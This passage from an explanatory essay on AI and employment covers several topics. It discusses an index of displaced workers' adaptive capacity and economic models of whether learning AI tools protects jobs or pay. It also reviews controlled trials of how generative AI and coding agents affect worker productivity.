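Here E is the number of people the destination occupation employs, s is how similar its skills are, and g is the growth BLS projects for it from 2024 to 2034. An occupation with 10 percent projected growth counts 1.1 times as much as one of the same size with no growth, so current size matters far more than the forecast. This is probably a good thing, since Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's growth forecasts have improved little on simply extending past trends.

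Manning and Aguirre chose the four parts because earlier research links each of them to the cost of losing a job. For example, US workers aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44. Workers whose skills were 10 points more transferable had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller. In Sweden, displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more than those in densely populated ones.

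To combine the four parts, they trim extreme values, measure how many standard deviations an occupation is from the average on each part, and take the mean. Suppose an occupation is 1.0 standard deviation below average on savings, 0.5 below on skills and 0.3 below on density, and that its share of older workers is 0.6 above average, which counts as −0.6. The mean of the four is −0.6. They then convert the mean to a percentile rank. If occupations with a lower mean employ 20 percent of workers, the score is 20 out of 100.

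Manning and Aguirre keep this score separate from exposure. They count the top quarter of workers by β, those in occupations at 46 percent or more, as highly exposed, and then split that group by adaptive capacity.

| Adaptive capacity of the occupation | Highly exposed workers |
|---|---|
| Above the median | 26.5 million |
| Below the median but above the bottom quarter | 4.5 million |
| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million |
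| Total | 37.1 million |

Exposure and adaptive capacity rise together, with a correlation of 0.50, so the workers most exposed to AI and the workers whom a layoff would hurt most are largely different people. In the sample, 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are both highly exposed and in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If the two measures were unrelated, that number would be about 9.3 million, and 18.6 million highly exposed workers would be above the median for adaptive capacity. Roughly 30 million other workers have equally low adaptive capacity but work in less exposed occupations.

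### Clerical workers

The 6.1 million come from ten occupations, and about 5 million of them are general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries. The other seven occupations include payroll clerks, court clerks and insurance sales agents. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, report that 86 percent of the group are women. The total depends on the cutoff. Receptionists, with 965,000 workers, score 30 and just miss the bottom quarter. Raising the cutoff to include scores of 29 and 30 would add about 1.3 million people, including the receptionists.

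These workers live all over the country. In nine out of ten urban areas they make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The share in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, is 2.9 percent.

Allison Elias of the University of Virginia, who studies the history of office work, expects clerical workers to have little say in how employers use AI. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026), she says that secretaries often hoped earlier office technology would free them for higher-level work, but that employers often expected them to do more for the same pay or less.

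### An office clerk and a financial analyst

General office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure, 50 percent, but clerks score 22 on adaptive capacity and analysts score 99. Each part of the index, such as age, location and savings, can matter after a layoff. For example, a hypothetical 58-year-old clerk in Frankfort with $2,000 in savings could have a harder time than a 34-year-old analyst in Seattle with $60,000.

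If the clerk's household spends $3,000 a month, the savings last about three weeks, not counting unemployment benefits. At $5,000 a month, the analyst's savings would last a year, which leaves time to turn down bad offers. The clerk also has fewer employers within reach, and if the state government cuts its clerical staff, many people with similar experience will apply for the same openings. At 58, the clerk is in the age group that has had the most trouble finding work again.

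The difference in skills is harder to judge. The clerk's experience with records, phones and forms suits jobs such as receptionist, payroll clerk or insurance claims clerk, which have exposure scores of 58, 50 and 54 percent. The analyst could move into marketing management or information security, which score 60 and 54 percent. The skills formula doesn't account for the exposure of the new job, so it can count a job as an option even if AI threatens that job too. The index may therefore overstate how much their skills would help either worker find another job.

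The index gives every clerk the same score of 22, whatever their circumstances. But a 30-year-old clerk in Chicago with a year's savings may recover from losing a job faster than a 56-year-old analyst who has spent their career at one small bank. Manning and colleagues make the same point about computer network architects, and warn that the scores of single occupations depend more on how the index is built than the overall pattern does.

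### Predicted and observed adjustment

Manning and Aguirre's index is a prediction based on what happened to people who lost jobs for reasons other than AI. It gives its four parts equal weight because nobody knows the right weights. It doesn't predict who will lose a job.

Exposed workers score well mostly because of their savings, so the choice of components in the score matters. Across occupations, exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. It also has a slight positive correlation with the share of older workers, which counts against exposed workers. Savings help people pay their bills and search for longer, but the evidence that they lead to a better job is weak. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without meaningfully raising later wages. A high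 score is therefore better evidence that someone could get through unemployment than that they would recover their old salary.

Professionals may lose more pay than clerks when they are displaced. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree took wage cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school, though a Swedish study found smaller losses among the more educated. If harm is measured by lost pay rather than hardship, it is less clear that analysts are better off than clerks.

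The index also relies on studies of local shocks such as plant closures, after which workers could look for similar jobs elsewhere. If AI reduced demand for clerks, analysts and programmers everywhere at once, the number of openings might matter more than a worker's savings or skills. Displaced workers could also crowd into less exposed jobs. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, which could make life harder for existing child care workers.

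Operating a telephone switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women until phone companies began automating it in the early twentieth century. Operators who lost their jobs were far more likely than their peers never to work again or to end up in lower-paid jobs, according to research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) described in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Within years, young women were finding new openings in restaurants and as secretaries. The occupation's decline therefore harmed the women already in it much more than those who would have joined it later.

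## What economic theory says about learning the tools

Savings and transferable skills help a worker after a layoff, but people recommend learning the tools as a way to avoid one. The basic economic argument is that an employer will pay a bookkeeper up to what her work brings in. If AI lets her close twelve sets of accounts a week instead of ten, her work brings in more. Rival firms would also pay more for her, so she should get some of the gain as higher pay. A colleague who still closes ten now looks expensive by comparison and is likely to be let go first when business is slow.

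Learning the tools may also help a worker get tasks that did not exist before. Most economists start from a framework by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Gans summarises in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. It separates a displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks, from a reinstatement effect, in which innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. For example, somebody has to decide what an AI agent may do with a customer's account and answer for the agent's mistakes, and an employer will probably first consider staff who know the tools.

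Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but neither settles how many bookkeepers firms will want once all of them have learned.

### Ten workers and a hundred units

Suppose a firm has ten workers who each produce 10 units a week, and its customers want 100 units a week whatever the price. If all ten learn a new tool that raises output to 12.5 units each, eight of them can produce everything the firm can sell. The other two lose their jobs even though they learned the tool too.

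Now suppose that only eight of the ten learn. Those eight can make all 100 units, so the firm lets the other two go. The firm cuts two workers in either case, so learning affects only which two lose their jobs. An observer would still take this as proof of the slogan, since both people lost their jobs to colleagues who use AI.

Each worker still has a good reason to learn. If nine of the ten have learned, the one who hasn't is certain to lose their job. If that person learns too and the firm then chooses at random whom to keep, their chance of staying is 80 percent. If nobody learned, all ten would keep their jobs, at least until a rival firm with trained staff undercut their employer.

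Customers usually buy more when the price falls, so fixed demand is an extreme case. For the general one, let g be the productivity gain (1.25 here) and e the elasticity of demand, written without its minus sign. If price falls in step with cost, it drops to 1/g of its old level, and customers buy g^e times as much. Each worker also makes g times as much, so the number of workers the firm needs changes by the factor

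g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

With g = 1.25 and e = 0.5, the factor is 1.25^(−0.5), or about 0.89, so the ten jobs become roughly nine. With e = 2, the factor is 1.25, and they become twelve or thirteen. An elasticity of 1 leaves employment unchanged, and with an elasticity of 0 it falls to eight workers, as in the first example.

The size of the productivity gain matters as much as the elasticity. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a calculator factory whose ten workers go from making one calculator a day each to making ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the factory needs only one of them. The table shows how many of the ten jobs remain for each size of gain.

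| Elasticity of demand | Jobs if each worker makes 1.25 times as much | Jobs if each worker makes 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 100 |

The last column is relevant to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in May 2026. According to Gans, Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. A worker who does only a tenth of the old job can produce ten times as much, so everyone stays employed only if customers buy ten times as much. That seems possible for legal advice, which many people now go without because of the price. It seems much less likely for payroll, because a company has only so many employees to pay.

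The formula also overstates employment in two ways. First, it treats wages as the firm's only cost. If wages are half of costs, a gain of 1.25 cuts the cost of a unit by 10 percent, not 20, and even at an elasticity of 2 the ten jobs become 9.9. Second, it assumes that the firm passes on the whole saving. If the firm keeps its price the same, customers have no reason to buy more, and two of the ten jobs are lost whatever the elasticity. But the formula can also understate employment because it leaves out quality, and a better service can attract customers at the old price.

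Nobody knows the elasticities well enough to rely on the results. With g = 1.25, the estimates for teachers in OpenAI's jobs framework imply that 12 to 14 percent of teaching jobs would be lost, while the study of Wisconsin teachers implies 6 percent.

Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Steele and Cruz point out that efficiency increases jobs in this way only if demand responds strongly to price and people are hard to replace in the work. In their example, software and analysts together produce ten reports. When the software becomes twice as efficient, output rises to 13.3 reports if the software is a poor substitute for analysts, and to 14.8 if it is a good one.

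That seemingly small difference matters a lot to the analysts. Under the same assumptions, a firm that wants only the original ten reports needs two-thirds of the analysts' hours if software is a poor substitute for them, and less than a fifth if it is a good one.

### Which tasks the tool takes over

Real workers, unlike the ten in the example, are not interchangeable. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson model jobs by the knowledge they require. They rank tasks from those anyone can do to those few people can, and assume that a person can do any task at or below their own level. A job combines tasks of different levels, and the worker must do all the tasks that machines don't.

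If machines take over a job's inexpert tasks, the remaining work is more specialised and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls relative to the average for the economy. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls, again relative to the average.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and were left with problem-solving that takes training. Inventory clerks lost the most skilled part of their job, which included checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking. The table gives the figures, with pay adjusted for inflation.

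| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Two occupations could fit a theory by luck, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. To measure expertise without relying on anyone's opinion of the tasks, they used the words in the task descriptions. A task counts as more expert if its description contains uncommon words associated with a particular field, such as engineering or masonry. They then compared the government's 1977 and 2018 task lists to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

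A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18 percent higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5 percent lower employment. Separately, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. A job can therefore come to require more expertise and pay more while AI reduces the number of people doing it.

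The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on employment. When Autor and Thompson looked only at the effect of removing routine tasks, the pay result held up well. The employment result became statistically significant only after they dropped four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators and office machine operators. They also had to leave out typists, who are the critics' favourite example, as well as mail carriers and bank tellers, because all of these occupations' 1977 tasks were routine and the model only applies when some work remains.

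In predicting employment, Autor and Thompson also assume that demand is elastic, with e above 1. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, as in the ten-worker example.

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the theory on generative AI by analysing hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Postings fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many exposed tasks. Pay rose where AI took over the routine parts of a job, as when a human resources specialist hands off paperwork and concentrates on difficult staff relations. Pay fell where AI could do the specialised parts, as for junior software engineers.

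Pay changed in the direction the model predicts, though Steele and Cruz describe the rises as slight. The fall in postings is harder to interpret, because hiring also slowed after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, and postings don't count people already in a job. Postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection. Klein Teeselink and Carey think firms there hesitate to hire people who may be hard to dismiss if AI later does their work.

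The value of learning a tool therefore depends on what the tool does. A human resources specialist who learns to use AI can hand off her paperwork and keep the work that requires the judgment employers pay her for. A junior engineer who learns to have AI write code no longer needs the skill that made him scarce, and many people who could never write code can now learn to do the same. In trials, novices often gain the most from the tools, which reduces the premium that experts can charge for their skill.

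The same worker can gain from automation at first and lose from it later. In Autor and Thompson's model, machines take over easier tasks before harder ones. Pay in an occupation rises while machines are doing only its easier tasks. Once they can do its hardest task, anyone can do what remains, so newcomers arrive and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no expertise. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find a similar pattern with a different model, which they fitted to estimates of workers' skills. They project that moderate exposure to generative AI will raise wages on average and that high exposure will lower them, with large differences between people in the same occupation. They also expect pay for social skills to rise and pay for analytical skills to fall.

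### Jobs that come apart and jobs that don't

Autor and Thompson assume that a worker has to do all the tasks in a job that machines don't do, but employers can sometimes split up a job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the employer can separate the tasks cheaply, the bundle is weak. AI then does its task alone, the worker is left with only the other, and employment falls if demand is inelastic enough. If separating them is costly, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work while the worker stays in charge of both tasks.

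Call centre work is probably a weak bundle. The company can send billing questions to software and complaints to staff, because staff can handle complaints without having answered the billing questions. A family doctor's work is closer to a strong bundle, since how a patient describes a symptom is part of the evidence for the diagnosis. Strong bundles often hold together because splitting up the tasks would take too much coordination. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* repeats Garicano's example of a historian who knows everything about one day in May 1775. However deep, that knowledge would not be worth the trouble of consulting the experts on the day before and the day after.

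In a strong bundle, the popular advice to learn the tools mostly works, because the worker stays and does the job better. In a weak bundle, as staff get better at passing billing questions to software, their manager can see more clearly that those questions don't need staff.

Tasks can also depend on each other because doing one badly spoils the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, the quality of a job's output is the quality of its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them.

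Suppose a consultant has 8 hours for an analysis and a presentation. The quality of each equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the two qualities. She gives each 4 hours, so her output is 4 × 4 = 16. Then a machine takes over the analysis and does it at a quality of 3. She can now spend all 8 hours on the presentation, and output rises by half to 3 × 8 = 24, although the machine is worse at the analysis than she was. Any machine with a quality above 2 would have raised output.

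A typical exposure score would rate the job in this example as 50 percent exposed, but the firm still needs a full-time consultant, and she is worth more to it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

The result changes if the machine can also do the presentation. The next table extends the example to a machine that is equally good at both tasks. The last column shows the most the firm would pay to keep the consultant, ignoring the cost of renting the machine.

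| Quality of the machine's work | Output with the consultant on one task | Output with the machine on both | What the consultant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| 7 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Output rises throughout, but the consultant's value to the firm peaks early and then disappears. A reader commenting on the article by Imas applied this to office workers, who would be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The example depends on the machine improving at both tasks together. If clients will only listen to a person, the presentation remains a bottleneck and her value keeps rising as the machine improves.

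Imas adds that the number of tasks in a job affects whether a firm automates any of them. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task, it saves little when a person still has to do nineteen others, but it saves the whole wage when that was the last task left. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who combine seven or eight tasks, even though consultants score much higher on exposure to AI.

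Employers can also rearrange the work, which takes longer. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) distinguish a short run, in which a firm fits AI into existing jobs at existing wages, from a long run, in which it redesigns the jobs and wages adjust. They model work as a sequence of steps. For instance, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. When AI does several consecutive steps, a person needs to check only the last one.

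Checking then takes the same time however long the chain is, so it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the data scientist could build the analysis by hand faster than she could check AI's version. If that step stood alone, she would do it herself. But if AI is drafting the report anyway and she will check that, letting it build the analysis too adds some risk of error but no extra checking. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Claude. People were more likely to give AI a particular step in workflows where they also gave it the neighboring steps.

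Being better than the machine at a particular task therefore protects workers less than it seems to. Skill with the tools in today's job doesn't guarantee a place in the redrawn one either. Demirer and colleagues say a firm may end up hiring one person, possibly a less skilled one, to check a long chain of tasks. They don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI lowers the cost of both combining tasks and splitting them up.

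Redrawing job boundaries can also protect one worker at another's expense. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) assumes that the most expert task in a job sets its pay. Giving a highly paid worker easy tasks therefore wastes expensive hours, but giving those tasks to someone else forces that person to reconstruct what the first worker already knew. In the model, employers draw job boundaries where these two losses balance, and keeping a senior job's tasks together can eliminate the less expert job whose task the machine took over.

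This might happen in a law firm. A partner used to have an associate review the documents in a case. AI can now do the review, but whoever directs it has to know the case, and the partner already does. The partner takes over the review, and the associate's job disappears. The associate may well have been better at using AI than the partner. Gans shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

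### Who keeps the gain

Even a worker who keeps the job may not be paid for the extra output. Suppose she earns $200 a day and makes 10 units, which sell for $20 each, and the firm has no other costs. With the tool she makes 12.5 units a day, and the cost of each falls to $16. If competition pushes the price down to $16, customers get the whole gain. If the firm can hold the price at $20 and her pay at $200, it keeps an extra $50 a day. If the price stays at $20 and she can bargain her pay up to $250, she gets the whole gain.

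Higher pay and more jobs are partly at odds here. The elasticity formula assumes that customers get the whole productivity gain through a lower price, and they buy more only because the price falls. If each worker's pay rises to $250 instead, the price stays at $20 and customers still want 100 units, so eight of the ten workers earn more and the other two lose their jobs.

Choudary argues in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'* that gains go to whoever controls the scarcest part of the system, which is rarely the worker. In one of Choudary's examples, clothing factories have become much more productive, but firms such as Shein, which decide what gets made and when, have captured almost all the value. In another, session musicians have had more recording work since streaming arrived, but the pay no longer justifies the effort. Choudary chose these cases to support the argument,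 though, and doesn't count the occupations where workers did benefit.

The long-run record is better. According to AI Frontiers, real income per worker in the United States is about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century, and labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. The makers of combine harvesters and computers take only a small share of that income. But these figures cover all workers. Much of the gain from the harvester reached people in other occupations, as cheaper food and better-paid work, which did little to help farmhands who lost their jobs.

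### Whether a common skill earns a premium

Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both work to prevent collisions, but the US median pay is $137,380 a year for controllers and $36,370 for crossing guards. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as their paper, use this pair to explain that expertise pays only when it serves a goal that has market value and is scarce. Crossing guards' expertise serves such a goal but isn't scarce.

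Skill with AI tools can fail the second condition too. If only one of the ten workers knows the tool, she produces $50 a day more than her colleagues, and another firm would pay for that. When all ten know it, she still produces 12.5 units, but her employer can replace her with someone equally good for $200, so she can't bargain for more. Choudary says that "productivity becomes a commodity" once tools are widely available.

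The simplest reply from defenders of the slogan is that a skill takes time to become common, and those who learn it early earn more in the meantime. Choudary's own essay includes an example of this. People who mastered Excel gained a good deal of power in their companies through the 1990s, even though it was ordinary office software.

Another reply is that a skill can be necessary without raising pay. Employers don't pay office clerks a bonus for being able to read, but they won't hire one who can't. On this view, learning AI keeps workers eligible for jobs even if it brings no rise, and those who refuse to learn will lose out. This seems right, and it is the best defence of the popular advice. But it offers workers much less than the slogan does, because in the ten-worker example all ten can be eligible and there are still only eight jobs.

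Choudary's deeper objection is that workers who race each other to learn a tool are focusing on the wrong threat. When shipping containers arrived, dockworkers might have worried about cranes, but some ports lost their trade as ships went elsewhere, and learning to operate a crane would not have helped workers there. The reply is that workers can still learn a tool even though they can't save a port, and that redesign doesn't always mean decline. Gans mentions bank tellers, whose work changed after cash machines spread while demand for banking grew. Both sides can be right, because learning the tool can be a worker's best move even if it achieves little.

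The reply most relevant to pay is that "using AI" covers skills that differ widely in scarcity. Almost anyone can ask a chatbot for a set of accounts, but far fewer people can tell that the accounts are wrong, and they mostly learned that by doing accounts, not by using AI. If Gans is right about senior and junior jobs, that ability could become even scarcer, because firms would have fewer junior posts where people could learn it.

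## Controlled trials of output and skill

How much a worker gains from learning the tools depends first on how the tools affect output. An experiment can measure that effect by assigning the tool at random, so that workers with and without it should differ on average only in having it. Surveys can't settle the question because workers who choose to use the tools may differ in other ways from those who don't. The usual advice to learn the tools relies heavily on four early studies, all of which predate today's AI agents. Three of the four assigned the tool at random.

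### Four early studies

In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang had 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and human resources staff, each do two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, for example a press release or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned that they could use it on the second one. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Professionals in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI. The ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time than the other group, about 16 minutes instead of 27, and scored 18 percent higher.

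The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. Most people submitted ChatGPT's text with light edits or none, and their grades were no higher than those for its raw output. The tasks suited ChatGPT, though, because they needed no knowledge of a particular firm. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

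*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support staff on the job at a Fortune 500 software firm, which was introducing an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The firm brought the tool in by stages, without random assignment, so the study used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in output among staff who had the tool with changes among staff who did not yet have it. Staff with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour. They finished each chat faster, handled more chats at once and solved a slightly larger share of them.

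Among less skilled and newer staff the gain was 30 percent. Staff with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled staff gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the assistant may have captured the best staff's practices and spread them to everyone else. If so, it helps newcomers, but it also leaves the firm with some of its best workers' know-how in software.

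The third study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026, tested what happens when AI is bad at a task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. About half developed an idea for a new product through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. The rest analysed a business problem using figures and interviews, a task the researchers had picked because it was beyond GPT-4.

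| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson in prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Suitable tasks: average minutes taken | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Unsuitable task: share of correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Unsuitable task: score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Unsuitable task: average minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the tasks suited to AI, consultants who used it finished 12 percent more work and did it 25 percent faster. Those who had scored below average on an earlier task without AI improved by 43 percent, and those above average by 17 percent. On the task not suited to AI, consultants who used it were more often wrong, but their answers read better.

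The last column matters most for the advice to learn the tools, because this study, unlike the other early ones, assigned instruction in the tool at random. The lesson raised quality a little where GPT-4 did well, but where it did badly, the people who had taken the lesson were the least likely to be right. With about 120 people in each group, the 11-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson helped people notice when GPT-4 was wrong.

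In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled trials that Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 manufacturer had run. Each company gave some of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code. Among the 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 46 percent. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were quicker to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Two of the paper's authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

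Trials like these measure output by counting things such as pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review. A developer using AI may split the same work into more pull requests, which would raise the count without raising output. Researchers don't agree on a better measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 indicators of productivity in research on coding assistants, with a typical study using five. Field experiments that count merged pull requests, meaning those accepted into the project, have found anything from no significant change to a significant rise, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

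### Experienced developers and newer tools

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided the counting problem by fixing the tasks in advance and timing them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that they wanted to do on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

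Average completion time was 19 percent higher when developers were allowed to use AI than when they were not. Before the trial, the developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had reduced it by about 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent.

The study had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. The setting also made it harder for AI to help, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for changes, and the developers already knew them very well. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not hold elsewhere or with later models. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is probably the more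 lasting result, because so many claims about AI's benefits rely on workers' own estimates.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial, as developers were taking up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. This time, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the ten returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

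METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were dropping out. More developers than before turned the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, though the first trial had paid $150, and the lower rate may also explain some refusals. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

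Suppose AI would cut one of a developer's tasks from 20 hours to 2, and two others from 5 hours to 4.5 each. It would reduce the total from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63 percent. If the developer keeps the big task out of the study for fear of having to do it by hand, the measured saving is 10 percent.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found signs of this variation even among the tasks that remained. AI cut task time by about 6 percent overall, but by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25 percent.

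Other methods give much larger but less reliable estimates. METR (2026) estimated from records of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 that tasks went 1.5 to 13 times faster. The analyst calls this a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because saving time on a task is not the same as creating more value. *2026 05 11 ai usage survey* (METR, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. It might have taken a long time to build by hand, but the researcher might never have bothered to make it.

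In METR's trials, AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025 and probably sped them up by the end of that year, though the size of the speedup is uncertain. Trials designed around agents are under way or have only recently finished. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* ran in July and August 2026 with employees of a large Indian IT firm. They wrote code with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one, and their code was graded with tests they couldn't see. The comparison should show whether a better model helps everyone or mainly those who already program well. Anthropic has not yet published results from its ongoing experiment, which gives social scientists access to Claude Code.

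### Who gains most

All four early studies found the largest gains among weaker or less experienced workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba that found the same pattern in customer service. An assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions made staff faster overall. Customers' ratings rose most for the fifth of staff who had been weakest beforehand and fell for the fifth who had been strongest.

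Trials inside a firm make it hard to compare workers by education, since firms tend to hire people with similar schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide, Galiani and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) outside firms, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. Participants solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant. They did better with AI, and those with less education gained substantially more.

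For newcomers, this is the best evidence in favour of learning the tools. It is less welcome to experienced staff, because in Autor and Thompson's model, pay in a job falls when a tool lets more people do it well. It also makes the slogan's prediction less clear, since an expert who uses the tool could still lose their job to a lower-paid novice who uses it too.

In some trials, AI helped stronger performers more. Shen and Tamkin cite a trial by Otis and colleagues in which small business owners in Kenya got advice from GPT-4. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while those who were doing badly got worse. A plausible reason is that owners have to judge which advice to follow, whereas customer service workers can often send a suggested reply unchanged.

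In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), participants comparable to early-career office workers taught themselves a technical subject, some with traditional materials and some with a large language model. The model raised performance on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who would benefit, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

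This trial gives the popular advice stronger support than any other here, since it suggests that skill with the tool is real and separate from general ability. But Anand randomly assigned access to the model, not skill in using it, so the people who check its answers may simply be more careful. Grades should capture some of that carefulness, though, and they predicted nothing. Anand recommends that firms give staff brief training in these skills, but the consultants' training was also brief, and it did not help them on the task where they most needed to check the answers.

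The type of task explains some of the disagreement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify tasks by how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much the parts depend on one another and how much context matters. They call a task complex if it rates high on at least three of the four. Novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but the results on complex tasks are mixed. Workers also gain more when they know the project well and judge their own abilities accurately.

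Anthropic finds in its Claude Code usage records that people decide what to build and the agent decides how, with signs that knowledge of the subject helps. If that division lasts as agents take over simple tasks, experienced workers may gain more from agents than they did from chatbots. Usage records are weaker evidence than a trial, however.

### Learning on the job with AI

Newcomers who perform like veterans with the tool are not necessarily learning the job, but those at the software firm seem to have learned something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how staff did when technical problems took the assistant down. Staff still solved more problems per hour than they had before getting the tool, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely.

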